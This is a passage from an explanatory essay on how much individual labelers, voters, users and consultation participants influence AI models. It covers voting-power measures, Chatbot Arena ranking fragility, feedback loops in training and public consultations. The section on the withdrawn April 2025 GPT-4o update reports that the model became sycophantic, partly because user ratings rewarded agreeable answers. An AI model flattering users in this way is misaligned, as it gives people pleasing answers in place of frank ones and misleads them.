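Limiting what a model can reveal about a person's labels also limits how much those labels can change the model. A person with an ε of 0.1 can have little influence on the model, however strong their reasons. This protects someone whose medical history is in the training data, but it also means that the input of a citizen invited to help shape a model has almost no effect on its own.

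The method of Zhang, Lei and colleagues has another drawback for people with unusual views. At each training step, it compares the average gradients of the people in a batch and drops anyone whose gradient isn't close to those of at least half the people in the batch. This keeps the noise low, but someone who consistently disagrees with most other labelers could lose all influence.

Privacy also makes it harder for people to change a model by acting together. Solanki and colleagues studied groups who alter their own data to do this, such as job applicants who add the same formatting mark to their resumes so that a screening system will link it to a skill. In tests on resumes, bank records and two sets of images, stronger privacy always meant the group had to supply a larger share of the data to succeed. But a company cannot use privacy to shut out a large group without making its model less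 accurate. Members of the group may also want some privacy, because it makes their participation harder to trace.

Solanki and colleagues warn that companies could use privacy as a pretext for resisting such groups, though they found no specific evidence of this. A developer that advertises both strong person-level privacy and meaningful individual input should explain how it can provide both.

### Does an undetectable effect count?

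Panda and colleagues write that if removing some data has no statistically significant effect, "we wouldn't miss it". This is a sensible rule for a developer cleaning a dataset. It also applies to some extent when a labeler claims credit for a released model's behavior. If reshuffling the data would change that behavior far more than removing her labels would, it would be misleading to call her labels the reason for it.

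But the rule doesn't work as a definition of having no influence, because whether an effect is detectable depends on how many training runs the analyst does. More runs would make the effect of firm C's labels easier to detect without making it larger. Small effects can also matter at scale. If firm C raises the answer rate by one percentage point on average and users ask such questions a million times, the expected result is 10,000 more answers, even though nobody could see the effect by comparing two models. And if 1,000 labelers each shift a behavior by a tenth of a standard deviation in the same direction, treating each effect as zero would wrongly make their combined effect zero.

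The μ in f-INE avoids this problem because it measures the size of an effect as well as whether the effect passes a test. An analyst who retrains models can do the same by reporting the estimated shift with its margin of error. With 20 runs of each kind, the 95% margin is about ±0.6 standard deviations. For firm C that is six points, so an estimate of zero would still be compatible with an effect six times as large as the real one.

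## Groups that matter when no single person does

Suppose 100 labelers vote on whether a model should answer a borderline medical question, and the model answers if at least 51 favor it. Seventy favor answering and 30 favor declining. No single labeler is pivotal, because changing any one vote would not change the result, yet the 70 in the majority together caused it. Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined, because it has more causes than were needed to produce it.

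Abizadeh, in *How Much Power Does a Voter Have?*, compares this to two assassins who shoot a victim at the same moment. Each helps to cause the death, although the other's shot alone would have killed the victim. It is hard to see how only the group could have caused the result if none of its members played any part in it. Several theorists have therefore tried to measure each member's part. A vote of 4 to 1 is small enough to compare their methods by hand.

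### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, count how many other votes would have to change before a person's vote became pivotal. If the smallest such number is k, the person's degree of responsibility is

1 / (1 + k).

Suppose four of five labelers favor answering. If one of them switched, the vote would be 3 to 2, and each of the remaining three would be pivotal. So k is 1 for each majority voter, and their responsibility is 1/2. The dissenter's responsibility is zero, because a vote for declining cannot cause the model to answer. In the 70-30 vote, 19 others would have to switch before a majority voter became pivotal, so each majority voter's responsibility is 1/20.

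These numbers add up to 3.5 in the 70-30 vote and would add up to 51 in a 51-49 vote, so they are not shares of a whole, and a developer could not use them to divide a payment. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) warns that they do not behave like probabilities either, although they always lie between 0 and 1.

The definition also applies to a trained model once an analyst has chosen a cutoff. In the earlier example, Ana and Ben both taught a reward model to give a bonus to answers that mention a pharmacist. The bonus was 0.952, and removing either labeler alone lowered it to 0.909. Suppose the outcome is whether the bonus exceeds one half. Without Ben's labels, removing Ana's would lower the bonus from 0.909 to zero, so she would be pivotal. Each of them therefore has a responsibility of 1/2, although each has a leave-one-out effect of only 0.043. With many labelers, an analyst might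 have to retrain the model on a very large number of combinations of their labels to find k.

The analyst also needs to know how the process worked. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it before Billy's arrives. Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle if Suzy's had missed, but his throw did not cause the damage. Similarly, if a developer reads labels one at a time and stops once three agree, a fourth labeler with the same view is only a backup and has no responsibility.

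Responsibility depends on how everyone actually voted, which a labeler does not know in advance. Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of blame as their expected responsibility, given what they believed before acting. If ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one has a live bullet, but nobody knows which, that marksman has a responsibility of 1 and the others have none. Each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Blame also applies to good outcomes. A labeler who votes for answering a question, and expects four others to vote by coin flip, has a degree of blame of 0.52 for the model answering it. The labeler's chance of being pivotal is 0.375, and the difference comes from possible votes of 4 to 1 and 5 to 0, in which the labeler is partly responsible.

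### The smallest group that could reverse the result

In *Groups Can Make a Difference*, Beisbart (2008) looks for the smallest group that includes a given voter and could have reversed the result by voting differently. The size of that group is the voter's rank, so a pivotal voter has rank 1. In the 4-1 vote, each majority voter has rank 2, because two of them could have reversed the result together. The dissenter has rank 3, because two majority voters would still have to switch.

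A voter's power at a given rank is the probability that the voter has that rank. If five voters decide by coin flip, each has a power of 3/8 at rank 1, 1/2 at rank 2 and 1/8 at rank 3. Power at rank 1 is the Penrose-Banzhaf measure, and a voter's powers at all ranks add up to 1.

Beisbart developed these measures partly for the case of five voters who never split more evenly than four to one, so no single voter is ever pivotal. If the 12 possible combinations of votes are equally likely, each voter's power is 0 at rank 1, 2/3 at rank 2 and 1/3 at rank 3. This calculation does not require knowing who influences whom, whereas the measure Beisbart proposed with Bovens does.

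A weakness of the method is that the group may not need the voter. In the 4-1 vote, the dissenter's group of three includes two majority voters who could reverse the result by themselves. By the same reasoning, even Luxembourg had power of rank 2 or higher from 1958 to 1972, although its vote could never make a difference. Beisbart considers counting only groups that need the voter, but rejects this because a voter's power would then depend on how that voter voted. Under the current definition, a voter's rank may depend more on how lopsided the other votes were than on the voter.

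Another objection is that some groups are much easier to form than others. Labelers who never meet can hardly act together, while a new guideline at firm A could change 49 labels at once. Beisbart replies that the measures cover the opportunities a vote leaves open, even those that would be hard to use. This is reasonable for comparing voting rules, but to find out which groups could realistically change a model, a developer would also need to know which people share instructions or talk to each other.

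### Partial causes

*A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates* (Abizadeh and Vetta, 2021) gives voters partial credit for a result that no single vote could have changed. A pivotal voter scores 1, and a voter on the losing side scores 0. To score any other voter, an analyst switches each vote on the winning side separately, keeps the cases where the result stays the same, and averages the voter's scores in those cases. If the voter is still on the winning side but not pivotal in one of those cases, the analyst repeats the procedure there.

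In the 4-1 vote, switching any one of the four majority votes changes the result to 3 to 2. A given majority voter is pivotal in the three cases where someone else's vote switches. In the fourth, her own vote switches, so she is on the losing side. Her score is therefore 3/4, and the dissenter's is zero.

A voter's score can also be read as the chance of becoming pivotal in a random walk. Voters on the winning side switch one by one, in random order, until any further switch would change the result. Under majority rule, this chance is the number of votes the winning side needed divided by the number it received, which is 3/4 in the small vote and 51/70, or 0.73, in the large one.

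| Measure | Majority voter, 4-1 | Dissenter, 4-1 | Majority voter, 70-30 | Dissenter, 70-30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pivotal | No | No | No | No |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 0 | 1/20 | 0 |
| Beisbart's rank | 2 | 3 | 20 | 21 |
| Recursive score | 3/4 | 0 | 0.73 | 0 |

A voter's recursive power is the average of this score over all possible votes, weighted by their probabilities. It hardly shrinks as the number of voters grows. With 1,001 labelers and majority rule, the winning side's scores add up to 501 in every possible vote, so interchangeable labelers each have a power of about 0.5. With 1,000,001 labelers, it is still about 0.5, while the Penrose-Banzhaf measure falls from 0.025 to 0.0008. A labeler with a recursive power of 0.5 can expect to be among the causes of the result even though they may have almost no chance of changing it.

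Abizadeh and Vetta defend the measure partly by proving that it meets conditions they would expect of any reasonable measure of a priori power. These include the following:

- only voters who can never make a difference have zero power, and adding such a voter changes nobody else's power,
- a voter who can take another's place in any winning group has at least as much power as the other,
- a voter does not lose power by receiving someone else's vote,
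- a bloc of two voters has at least as much power as the stronger of them,
- two voters do not gain power by quarreling and refusing to cooperate.

*The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* (Abizadeh and Vetta, 2022) adds five conditions about voters with a veto. The recursive measure meets all five, while the Penrose-Banzhaf measure fails four and the Shapley-Shubik index fails two. Such conditions can rule a measure out, but several measures might meet them all, so the case for the recursive measure also depends on whether partial causation is the right thing to measure.

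Partial causation matters most for permanent minorities. Suppose one of five labelers always disagrees with the other four. Nobody is ever pivotal, so empirical decisiveness is zero for all five. The recursive measure gives 3/4 to each member of the majority and zero to the dissenter. Abizadeh argues that this explains why members of permanent minorities, such as Black Americans or French-speaking Canadians, have less power even when every vote counts equally.

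However, the score of 3/4 comes from votes of 3 to 2, which never happen in this group. Napel and Widgrén would presumably reject it, since they give no weight to situations that cannot arise. The recursive measure also gives credit to people who merely agree with the majority, but only if their vote could matter under the rule, so the little brother in Napel and Widgrén's example would score zero.

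### Two votes out of 57,477

Chatbot Arena is a website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two AI models and choose the better one. The site fits Bradley-Terry scores to these votes and ranks the models by score. Unlike votes on the same side in a simple majority vote, these votes are not all interchangeable. Developers use the rankings to evaluate and design models, so the votes may influence future models indirectly.

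First place in the ranking is a threshold outcome, and a set of votes whose joint removal changes it is a flipping set. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, developed a fast way to look for small ones. Testing every pair among 57,477 votes would mean refitting the scores 1.65 billion times. Their method instead works as follows:

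1. Fit the scores to all the votes, and pick the two models with the closest scores on either side of the cutoff, such as first and second place.
2. Use an influence function to estimate how much each vote adds to the gap between the two scores.
3. Select the votes that do the most to keep the higher model ahead, up to a set share of the data, and add up their influences to predict the new gap.
4. Remove these votes, refit all the scores and check whether the two models have changed places. If they haven't, try the next closest pair.

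The influence estimates only select candidates, and the exact refit confirms every reported change. Training randomness doesn't affect the refit, because the Bradley-Terry scores have a single best fit. On a dataset of about 50,000 votes, the whole check took less than three minutes on a personal computer.

Removing two of the 57,477 votes swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. Huang and colleagues ran the same test on other platforms where people or language models compare AI systems, and on two sports.

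| Dataset | Judges | Removals that changed first place | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | Game results | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
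| MT-bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| ATP tennis | Match results | 6 of 278 | 2.16% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

These are historical datasets, and the figures do not describe any current leaderboard.

In both of the deciding votes on Chatbot Arena, a user preferred a much lower-ranked model to one of the two leaders. Surprising votes like these tend to have the most influence, as the minority's labels did in the earlier example of answers A and B. One user had asked how to package Python code, and the other wanted ideas for C++ projects to put on a student's CV. GPT-5.1 judged that a typical user would have preferred the leader's answer both times, but the votes may still have been sincere.

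Changing which models ranked in the top three required removing 29 votes. Changing the top five required removing three, and changing the top ten required removing only one. The user who cast that one vote was therefore pivotal for which models made the top ten.

MT-bench was much harder to change. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because it uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, most of them graduate students. It also compares only six models, so wider gaps between them may help explain the difference. On Chatbot Arena, a wider gap below the leader made the top spot harder to change. Changing the leader took 38 further removals after the researchers deleted every vote involving the second-place model, and 63 after they deleted every vote involving the models in second to fifth place.

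Chatbot Arena also publishes a ranking that allows for statistical uncertainty by letting models share a place if their confidence intervals overlap. This ranking was only somewhat more robust, since removing 29 votes was enough to change which models were in first place.

### The worst case and the average voter

Huang and colleagues chose the two votes after seeing all the others, looking for the ones that would hurt the leader most, so their result doesn't show that the average Chatbot Arena user has much power. They also ran 100 trials in which they removed a random 1% of the votes, or about 575, and the leader kept first place in 77 of them. When they removed a random 0.1%, it kept first place 97% of the time. On all the other datasets, removing a random 1% never changed the leader.

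If the two votes were the only flipping pair, someone picking two votes at random would have a 1 in 1.65 billion chance of finding them. There may be other pairs, since the fit uses only which models met and which won, and many votes have similar effects. But the chance is presumably still small.

Degrees of responsibility and blame fit these two users fairly well. If removing just one of their votes was not enough to change the order of the top two models, each user has a responsibility of 1/2 for that order, counting a removal as a change. But when they voted, neither could have known that the result would be so close or that so few other votes would matter as much. Their degree of blame, which is their expected responsibility given what they knew, was therefore tiny.

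The same caution applies to a labeler who belongs to a small flipping set for some behavior of a released model. A model has many behaviors, and an analyst who checks enough of them will probably find some that depend on a handful of labels. The finding is more informative if the analyst chose the behavior before looking at the labels.

### Why individual scores do not add up

The search adds up individual influences, so it can miss flipping sets. Several votes may have a large effect together even though none appears influential alone. Statisticians call this masking, and it happened with Ana and Ben.

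One remedy is to remove the most influential input, recalculate everyone's scores and repeat. Once Ana's labels are gone, Ben's leave-one-out effect rises from 0.043 to 0.909, so recalculating shows that his labels matter when hers are absent. Huang and colleagues did not use this slower method, because they only needed to show that small flipping sets exist. The smallest sets may therefore be smaller than the ones they found, and a ranking that passes their test may still be fragile.

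A group's voting power isn't always the sum of its members' powers either. Beisbart defines a group's power as the chance that its members could reverse the result by voting together. If five voters flip coins, each has a power of 3/8 and any two have 3/4, which equals the sum. But any three have a power of 1, which is less than the sum of 9/8. If at least four of the five always agree, each voter has a power of zero, but any two have a power of 1/2.

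Abizadeh and Vetta give two reasons why a bloc can have less power than its members had separately. The members give up the freedom to vote differently from one another, and extra votes are worth less once the bloc has nearly all it needs.

To measure the effect of an annotation firm, or of all the labelers who share a view, an analyst should remove or reverse the whole group's labels at once. For a group chosen in advance, this takes no more training runs than testing one person, and the effect is usually easier to detect. The difficulty is deciding which groups to test, since there are too many to test them all. Groups that share an employer, guideline or background would be a sensible starting point.

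### How large a coordinated group must be

A group that always votes together decides a majority vote whenever the margin among the other voters is smaller than the group's size. How large the group must be depends on how the others vote, as does an individual's chance of being pivotal.

Suppose a coordinated group joins a million other voters. If each of the others votes by flipping a coin, their margin has a standard deviation of 1,000 votes, so a group of 2,000 decides the result about 95% of the time. If support among the others instead varies from question to question, with an average of 50% and a standard deviation of five percentage points, a group of 2,000 decides only about 1.6% of questions. Deciding 95% of them would take a group of about 196,000.

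For a model that samples its responses, the size a group needs to change the model's behavior depends mainly on how hard training pushes toward high scores, measured by β. Suppose the model is equally likely to answer or not before training, and all labels from outside the group split evenly. To raise the model's answer rate from 50% to 60%, a group that always favors answering must supply 20% of the labels if β is 1, but only about 2% if β is 10.

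People can also coordinate to manipulate a result. Huang and colleagues cite a finding that a few hundred rigged votes among 1.7 million, or about 0.02%, can significantly change Chatbot Arena's top rankings. A leaderboard is probably easier to manipulate than a chatbot, because it fits one score per model directly to the votes, while a chatbot's behavior also depends on its starting point and on labels for many other prompts.

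A developer could measure how large a group must be to change its model's behavior by choosing random groups that supply 1%, 5% and 20% of the labels on a contested question, changing all their labels to "answer" and retraining. Random groups would show the effect of size alone. Real groups with shared views might already agree on many of the labels, so changing them would have less effect.

Randomness in training limits how small a group this test could detect. Suppose again that the answer rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of ten points. With 20 runs of each kind, the developer can reliably detect a shift of about nine points. If the other labels split evenly, a coordinated group would need to supply about 18% of all the labels to cause that shift with β at 1, and about 1.8% with β at 10.

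## What lies between people's input and the model's behavior

The measures described so far apply to a fixed set of labels or votes. They may cover most of the path from input to behavior for a paid labeler, whose comparisons go straight into a reward model. Input from users and citizens reaches the model less directly. A user's rating changes the chatbot that later users will rate, and a citizen's answer in a consultation reaches the model only if the developer turns it into a rule.

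### Ratings that change later ratings

Data values and influence functions assume that removing one person's data would leave everyone else's data as it was. This is false when a model helps to produce its own training data. A thumbs-up changes the chatbot, the changed chatbot gives later users different answers, and those users rate the answers they get. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, separates two questions about such a rating:

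- Replay: how would the final model differ if it had not learned from this rating but had then received exactly the same later data?
- Recollection: how would the final model differ if it had not learned from this rating and had then collected new data, behaving as it would have without the rating?

The two questions have the same answer when the dataset is fixed, but their answers can differ, even in direction, when a chatbot learns from its users.

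Suppose a chatbot answers questions about business plans either agreeably or critically, and starts out agreeable 25% of the time. Dana gets an agreeable answer and clicks thumbs-up, and training raises the chance of an agreeable answer to 50%. Eli asks next and clicks thumbs-up whichever answer he gets. The training rule, which Rege also uses, raises the log-odds of a rewarded answer by a step size divided by the answer's probability before the update, so rare answers get larger boosts. The step size is 0.27 for Dana's rating and 1.5 for Eli's.

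| | With Dana's rating | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Eli gets an agreeable answer | 50% | 25% |
| Final chance of agreeable answers if Eli got one | 95.3% | 99.3% |
| Final chance of agreeable answers if Eli got a critical one | 4.7% | 4.3% |
| Average final chance | 50% | 28.1% |

Replay holds fixed the answer Eli received. Averaged over the two answers he was equally likely to get, removing Dana's rating raises the final chance of an agreeable answer from 50% to 51.8%, so her thumbs-up seems to have made the chatbot slightly less agreeable. Recollection also includes her rating's effect on which answer Eli received. Without her rating, he would probably have received and rewarded a critical answer, so on this measure Dana made the chatbot about 22 percentage points more agreeable.

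For a small change in a rating's weight, Rege shows that

influence under recollection = average influence under replay + Σ Q′(c) × F(c).

Here c is a possible sequence of later data, Q′(c) is the rate at which its probability changes as the rating gains weight, and F(c) is the final behavior the sequence produces. Attribution methods for fixed datasets leave out the second term. In the example, which removes the whole rating, the corresponding terms are −1.8 and 23.7 points, so these methods miss nearly all of Dana's effect.

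Better replay estimates would not solve this. Rege constructs pairs of cases with identical records and identical results for every possible replay. In both cases, the next user is equally likely to give a good or a bad rating. But extra weight on the first rating would make a good rating more likely in one case and less likely in the other, so the true influence could be +1 in the first and −1 in the second. The records of a single run don't show how extra weight would have changed the later data.

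There is an exception when the model affects later data only through its choice of answers and the analyst knows the probability of each choice. The analyst can then reweight the records. Without Dana's rating, Eli would have been half as likely to get an agreeable answer and one and a half times as likely to get a critical one. Applying these weights to the retrained results gives the correct 28.1%. The method works only if every answer the altered model might give also had some chance of appearing in the real run, and if Eli would have used the chatbot anyway and asked the same question. It fails if a more flattering chatbot attracts different users or encourages people to ask for different things, which may well happen.

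Replay is also a good approximation when training moves in small steps and the model never becomes nearly certain of its choice. The gap then shrinks with the square of the step size, while the influence shrinks only in proportion to it. One click surely moves a large chatbot very little, but the later training has to move in small steps too. A developer that collects millions of ratings, trains a new model on them and releases it to collect more may be taking quite large steps. Rege's examples are tiny two-choice learners, so they don't show how large the gap is for a real chatbot. The same problem arises with paid labelers whenever a developer collects comparisons in rounds.

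### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The developer also decides how much users' ratings count. OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals at once and chooses the weight of each. Suppose there are two signals, a main score and a user score that averages ratings between −1 and 1. A flattering answer gets 0.4 less than a frank one on the main score and 0.8 more on the user score. If the user score has a weight of 25% and the main score has the other 75%, the frank answer scores 0.1 higher overall. If the user score's weight rises to 40%, the flattering answer scores 0.08 higher with the same ratings. If a million users rated the flattering answer, reversing one of their ratings would change its combined score by less than 0.000001.

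Something like this may have happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's model at the time, and withdrew the update within days because it was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update included a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It thinks the user ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes rate agreeable answers more highly.

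Users' reactions also affected the decision to launch. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their ratings, side-by-side choices and usage with those for the old model. These users seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required before launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI sided with the users and completed the release on April 25. It monitored the release for two days, including user feedback, then changed the model's standing instructions and began restoring the previous version on April 28.

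Users as a group may have influenced ChatGPT in training, in the trial before launch, and in the withdrawal. The evidence is strongest for the trial, because OpenAI says outright that it launched the model because of positive signals from users who tried it. The evidence is weaker for training, because OpenAI made several changes at once. To isolate the effect of the ratings, OpenAI would have to train the same model without the thumbs signal and compare the two, and it doesn't mention such a test in its account.

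The episode provides almost no evidence about any single user's influence. OpenAI describes only aggregate measures and does not give the number of ratings or their weight. Even a user in the small trial group could have been pivotal only if the averages were close to some cutoff, and there may have been no cutoff, since OpenAI weighed the results against other evidence.

Afterward, it was mostly OpenAI's own staff who gained influence. The company promised to let concerns about behavior block a launch even when user trials go well, which gives its testers' doubts more influence than they had in April. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier OpenAI statement, also promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Both changes alter the effect a user's click can have, without involving the user.

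### From a consultation to a rule

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) briefly describes how participants' input reached the model in Anthropic's 2023 Collective Constitutional AI project. A roughly representative sample of the US public proposed and evaluated principles for an AI system. Anthropic removed duplicates, reworded the principles slightly and trained a research model on them. It later used one of the principles to train a model it released.

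A released model learned from that clause. A supporter's influence on the model depends on whether the clause would have been kept without their support and whether Anthropic would have written something similar anyway. A participant whose favorite principle was used only in the research model had no direct effect on the product people use.

In 2025, OpenAI consulted people about its Model Spec, a document that describes how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people living in 19 countries took part, about a third of them in the United States, and all of them could read English. Each participant reviewed five to 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. Participants also rated ready-made criteria for a good answer and could write their own, but they did not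 read the Model Spec itself.

OpenAI then had a language model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. This is evidence of success rather than influence, because the Model Spec already existed and the rankings would have been the same without the participants. The figure may also overstate how well the Model Spec itself matches participants' preferences. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had already learned from data on human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the document.

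Any influence therefore had to come from the disagreements, which clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals in two ways. In one, a language model looked for patterns of disagreement, drafted changes and tested whether they brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a language model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed some things the automated method missed, such as how participants would want a model to treat indirect signs of suicidal intent.

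Staff then reviewed the proposals internally, weighing them against safety policy, practical limits and product changes already under way. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news article, lists the main results. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content "crafted for an unspecified or broad audience". It refused to allow more political content tailored to particular people, despite substantial support among participants, because of the risk of large-scale individualized political targeting. Participants had also supported erotica for consenting adults, but OpenAI put off a decision on it.

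On tailored political content, the participants as a group apparently failed to change the rule, so no single participant can have changed it either. The effect of the clarification is harder to judge. OpenAI calls a change a clarification when participants wanted something that already fit its principles but the wording was unclear, so the models may have behaved much the same before and after. OpenAI did not check its final proposals with participants, and its report does not compare a model's behavior under the old and new wording.

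A follow-up came in January 2026. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, took the criteria from the same consultation and built a scoring system from them. After cleaning, they had about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. In the full version, each criterion that an answer meets adds

average rating × (number of raters)^(1/4),

where ratings run from −10 to 10. The fourth root gives one person a surprisingly large say. A criterion that only its author rated, at 10, counts as much as one that 16 people rated at 5 on average. A shorter version keeps at most four compatible criteria per prompt, mainly the highest rated, and Hitzig and colleagues note that it often reflects the dominant views in the group. Someone whose criterion doesn't make the final four, and isn't merged into one that does, has no effect on the shorter version's scores.

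To test the scores, 982 people ranked new answers to 140 of the prompts. They preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Hitzig and colleagues then used the scores to compare existing models in the GPT-5 family. This links participants' views to measured behavior, but only for evaluation, since they did not train a model on the criteria and test whether its behavior changed.

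### Multiplying power across stages

A consultation followed by internal review resembles an election with several levels. In *Banzhaf Power in Hierarchical Voting Games*, Randolph, Goktas and Greenwald (2024) study elections in which the result of one vote feeds into another, as in the US electoral college. A vote is balanced if, however people divide into two camps, exactly one camp has enough votes to win. When every level is balanced, a voter's Penrose-Banzhaf power is their power within their own group multiplied by the group's power at the next level, and so on to the top.

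This makes large systems practical to analyze. Randolph and colleagues calculated that a voter in the Slovenian town of Velenje has about three times as much power over the country's National Council as a voter in the capital, Ljubljana. Calculating this directly would have meant checking every group that could be formed from about two million voters.

The same approach works for a panel of 1,001 citizens who vote on whether a model should answer borderline medical questions. If each member votes by flipping a fair coin, the square-root law gives each a power of about 0.025. If the developer must also consent, and does so half the time whatever the panel decides, a member changes the result only when the other 1,000 split evenly and the developer consents. This halves each member's power to about 0.013.

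A panel member's power depends on how much authority the developer has agreed to give the panel. Ovadya and colleagues grade consultations by this authority. At level 1, the panel only informs the developer. At level 2, its decision takes effect unless the developer amends or vetoes it through a process set in advance. At level 3, its decision is binding.

| What happens to the panel's decision | Level | One member's power |
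|---|---|---|
| It is binding | 3 | 0.025 |
| The developer vetoes it half the time | 2 | 0.013 |
| Two departments each veto it half the time, independently | 2 | 0.006 |
| The developer treats it as advice | 1 | 0 |

The last figure is zero because the developer doesn't have to do anything, however the panel votes. Under the rules, the panel's members have no voting power, like Luxembourg before 1973. Both consultations seem to belong at level 1, since the companies decided what to do with the results.

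Advice can still matter. If a developer adopts a rule 60% of the time when a narrow majority of the panel supports it and 20% of the time when a narrow majority opposes it, each member's chance of changing the result is 0.025 × 0.4, or 0.01. But this power comes from the developer's habits, which the developer can change at any time.

Multiplying does not always give the right power. A requirement that both the panel and the developer agree is unbalanced, because neither can pass the rule alone. In this case the product is right for the panel's members but can be wrong for others. Suppose a three-person panel must be unanimous and the developer must consent. If each member votes by coin flip, the panel approves one time in eight, so the developer's consent matters only that often. Looking only at the top level would give the developer a power of 1/2. Randolph and colleagues show how to correct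 for this by counting the winning and losing groups at every level.

The product also assumes that the developer's consent doesn't depend on how close the vote was. A developer is probably more willing to follow a landslide than a vote of 501 to 500. If it accepts only a tenth of such narrow results, each member's power is 0.0025, even if it accepts most clear ones. OpenAI's consultation concentrated on preferences that participants widely shared, which works somewhat like a higher quota. If a rule needs 601 of the 1,001 votes and members vote by coin flip, each member's chance of being pivotal falls to about 5 in 100 billion. If every level of support is equally likely, the chance is one in 1,001 whatever the quota, so the effect of concentrating on widely shared preferences depends greatly on how opinion varies.

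The final stage is the rule's effect on the model's behavior, which voting power doesn't measure. If adopting the rule makes the model answer 30 percentage points more often, a panel member with a voting power of 0.013 changes the answer rate by about 0.4 points on average. A developer could measure the rule's effect by training models with and without it. The developer could also rerun an automated drafting process without one participant's responses and check whether the proposed rule changes. Outsiders could attempt this rerun for OpenAI's consultation, because OpenAI published the participants' responses. The internal review is the hardest part to test, because staff would have to decide again without knowing their first decision.

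### Who writes the questions

Even a binding vote gives people power only over the questions they get to answer. Suppose people disagree about how a model should behave on 100 questions, and the developer puts 20 of them to the panel of 1,001. Each member has a power of 0.025 on those 20 and none on the other 80, so their average power across all 100 is 0.005. The panel's real influence may be even smaller if the developer picks questions where it can predict the answer or doesn't mind losing.

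The order of the questions can also decide the result. Divide the panel into three groups of nearly equal size, so that any two form a majority, and give them these preferences:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answer | Refer to a pharmacist | Decline |
| 2 | Refer to a pharmacist | Decline | Answer |
| 3 | Decline | Answer | Refer to a pharmacist |

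If a majority prefers answering to referring, referring to declining, and declining to answering, the developer can get any of the three without casting a vote. It holds two votes, the second between the winner of the first and the remaining option, and the option it saves for last always wins. Such circular preferences may be uncommon, but a developer who can leave an option out altogether doesn't need them to influence the result. In Napel and Widgrén's example, where voters could only accept or reject a proposal, the agenda setter had about four times as much power as a voter.

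OpenAI controlled much of the agenda in its consultation. It selected the prompts, and language models wrote the answers that participants ranked, so participants could not vote for any other answer. OpenAI acknowledges that the choice of prompts shaped the feedback. Participants could write their own criteria, but as Hitzig and colleagues explain, no other participant saw them, so a good suggestion could not win support. The ready-made criteria may also have steered people toward certain concerns. In Collective Constitutional AI, by contrast, members of the public helped set the agenda by proposing principles as well as voting on them.

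A very broad question can leave people with little influence too. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) says the company asked 81,000 users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI. The replies it quotes are about people's lives, such as having time to cook with a parent, and someone would have to do a lot of interpreting to turn them into a rule for a model. Company staff also do at least some of the drafting. In *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, Carlsmith (2026) describes helping, as an employee, to write the constitution for Anthropic's model Claude.

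The higher levels in Ovadya and colleagues' scheme concern who controls the agenda. At level 4, the developer commits to holding a binding process whenever a set condition is met, such as the release of a new model, so it can no longer avoid a question by not asking it. At level 5, democratic bodies also decide when and how such processes take place, so the developer no longer decides alone which votes are held. One member of a 1,001-person panel would still have a power of only 0.025 over a single majority vote.

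## Is being pivotal what people are owed?

On a binding panel of 1,001 people who vote by coin flip, each member has a 1 in 40 chance of casting the deciding vote on a rule for a chatbot. Philosophers disagree about whether developers owe people such a chance. Some say developers owe everyone equal power over the decision. Others give priority to a good decision, a fair procedure, or reasons that the losing side could accept.

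### Equal power and its rivals

The case for equal power is about social equality. The philosopher Niko Kolodny argues that democracy is part of relating to one another as social equals. Democracy in this sense gives everyone an equal opportunity to influence political decisions, as Ryan Cox explains in *Democracy and Social Equality* (2022).

Suppose a developer's staff set all of a chatbot's rules and set them well. Users would get good answers, but they could still object that a few people had made the rules for everyone. Kolodny's *Replies*, a response to critics, calls such objections complaints against inferiority. Equal influence is one remedy. Another is to change the arrangement so that it no longer gives some people greater power or authority than others. A developer could try the second by letting each user choose how cautious the chatbot is, so that nobody decides for anyone else.

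People can have an equal opportunity to influence a model and still end up with unequal power over it. If a developer drew its panel of 1,001 at random from ten million users, each user would have about one chance in 10,000 of getting a seat. Anyone who turned a seat down could hardly complain of having had no say. A developer that recruits only through annotation firms gives most users no such opportunity.

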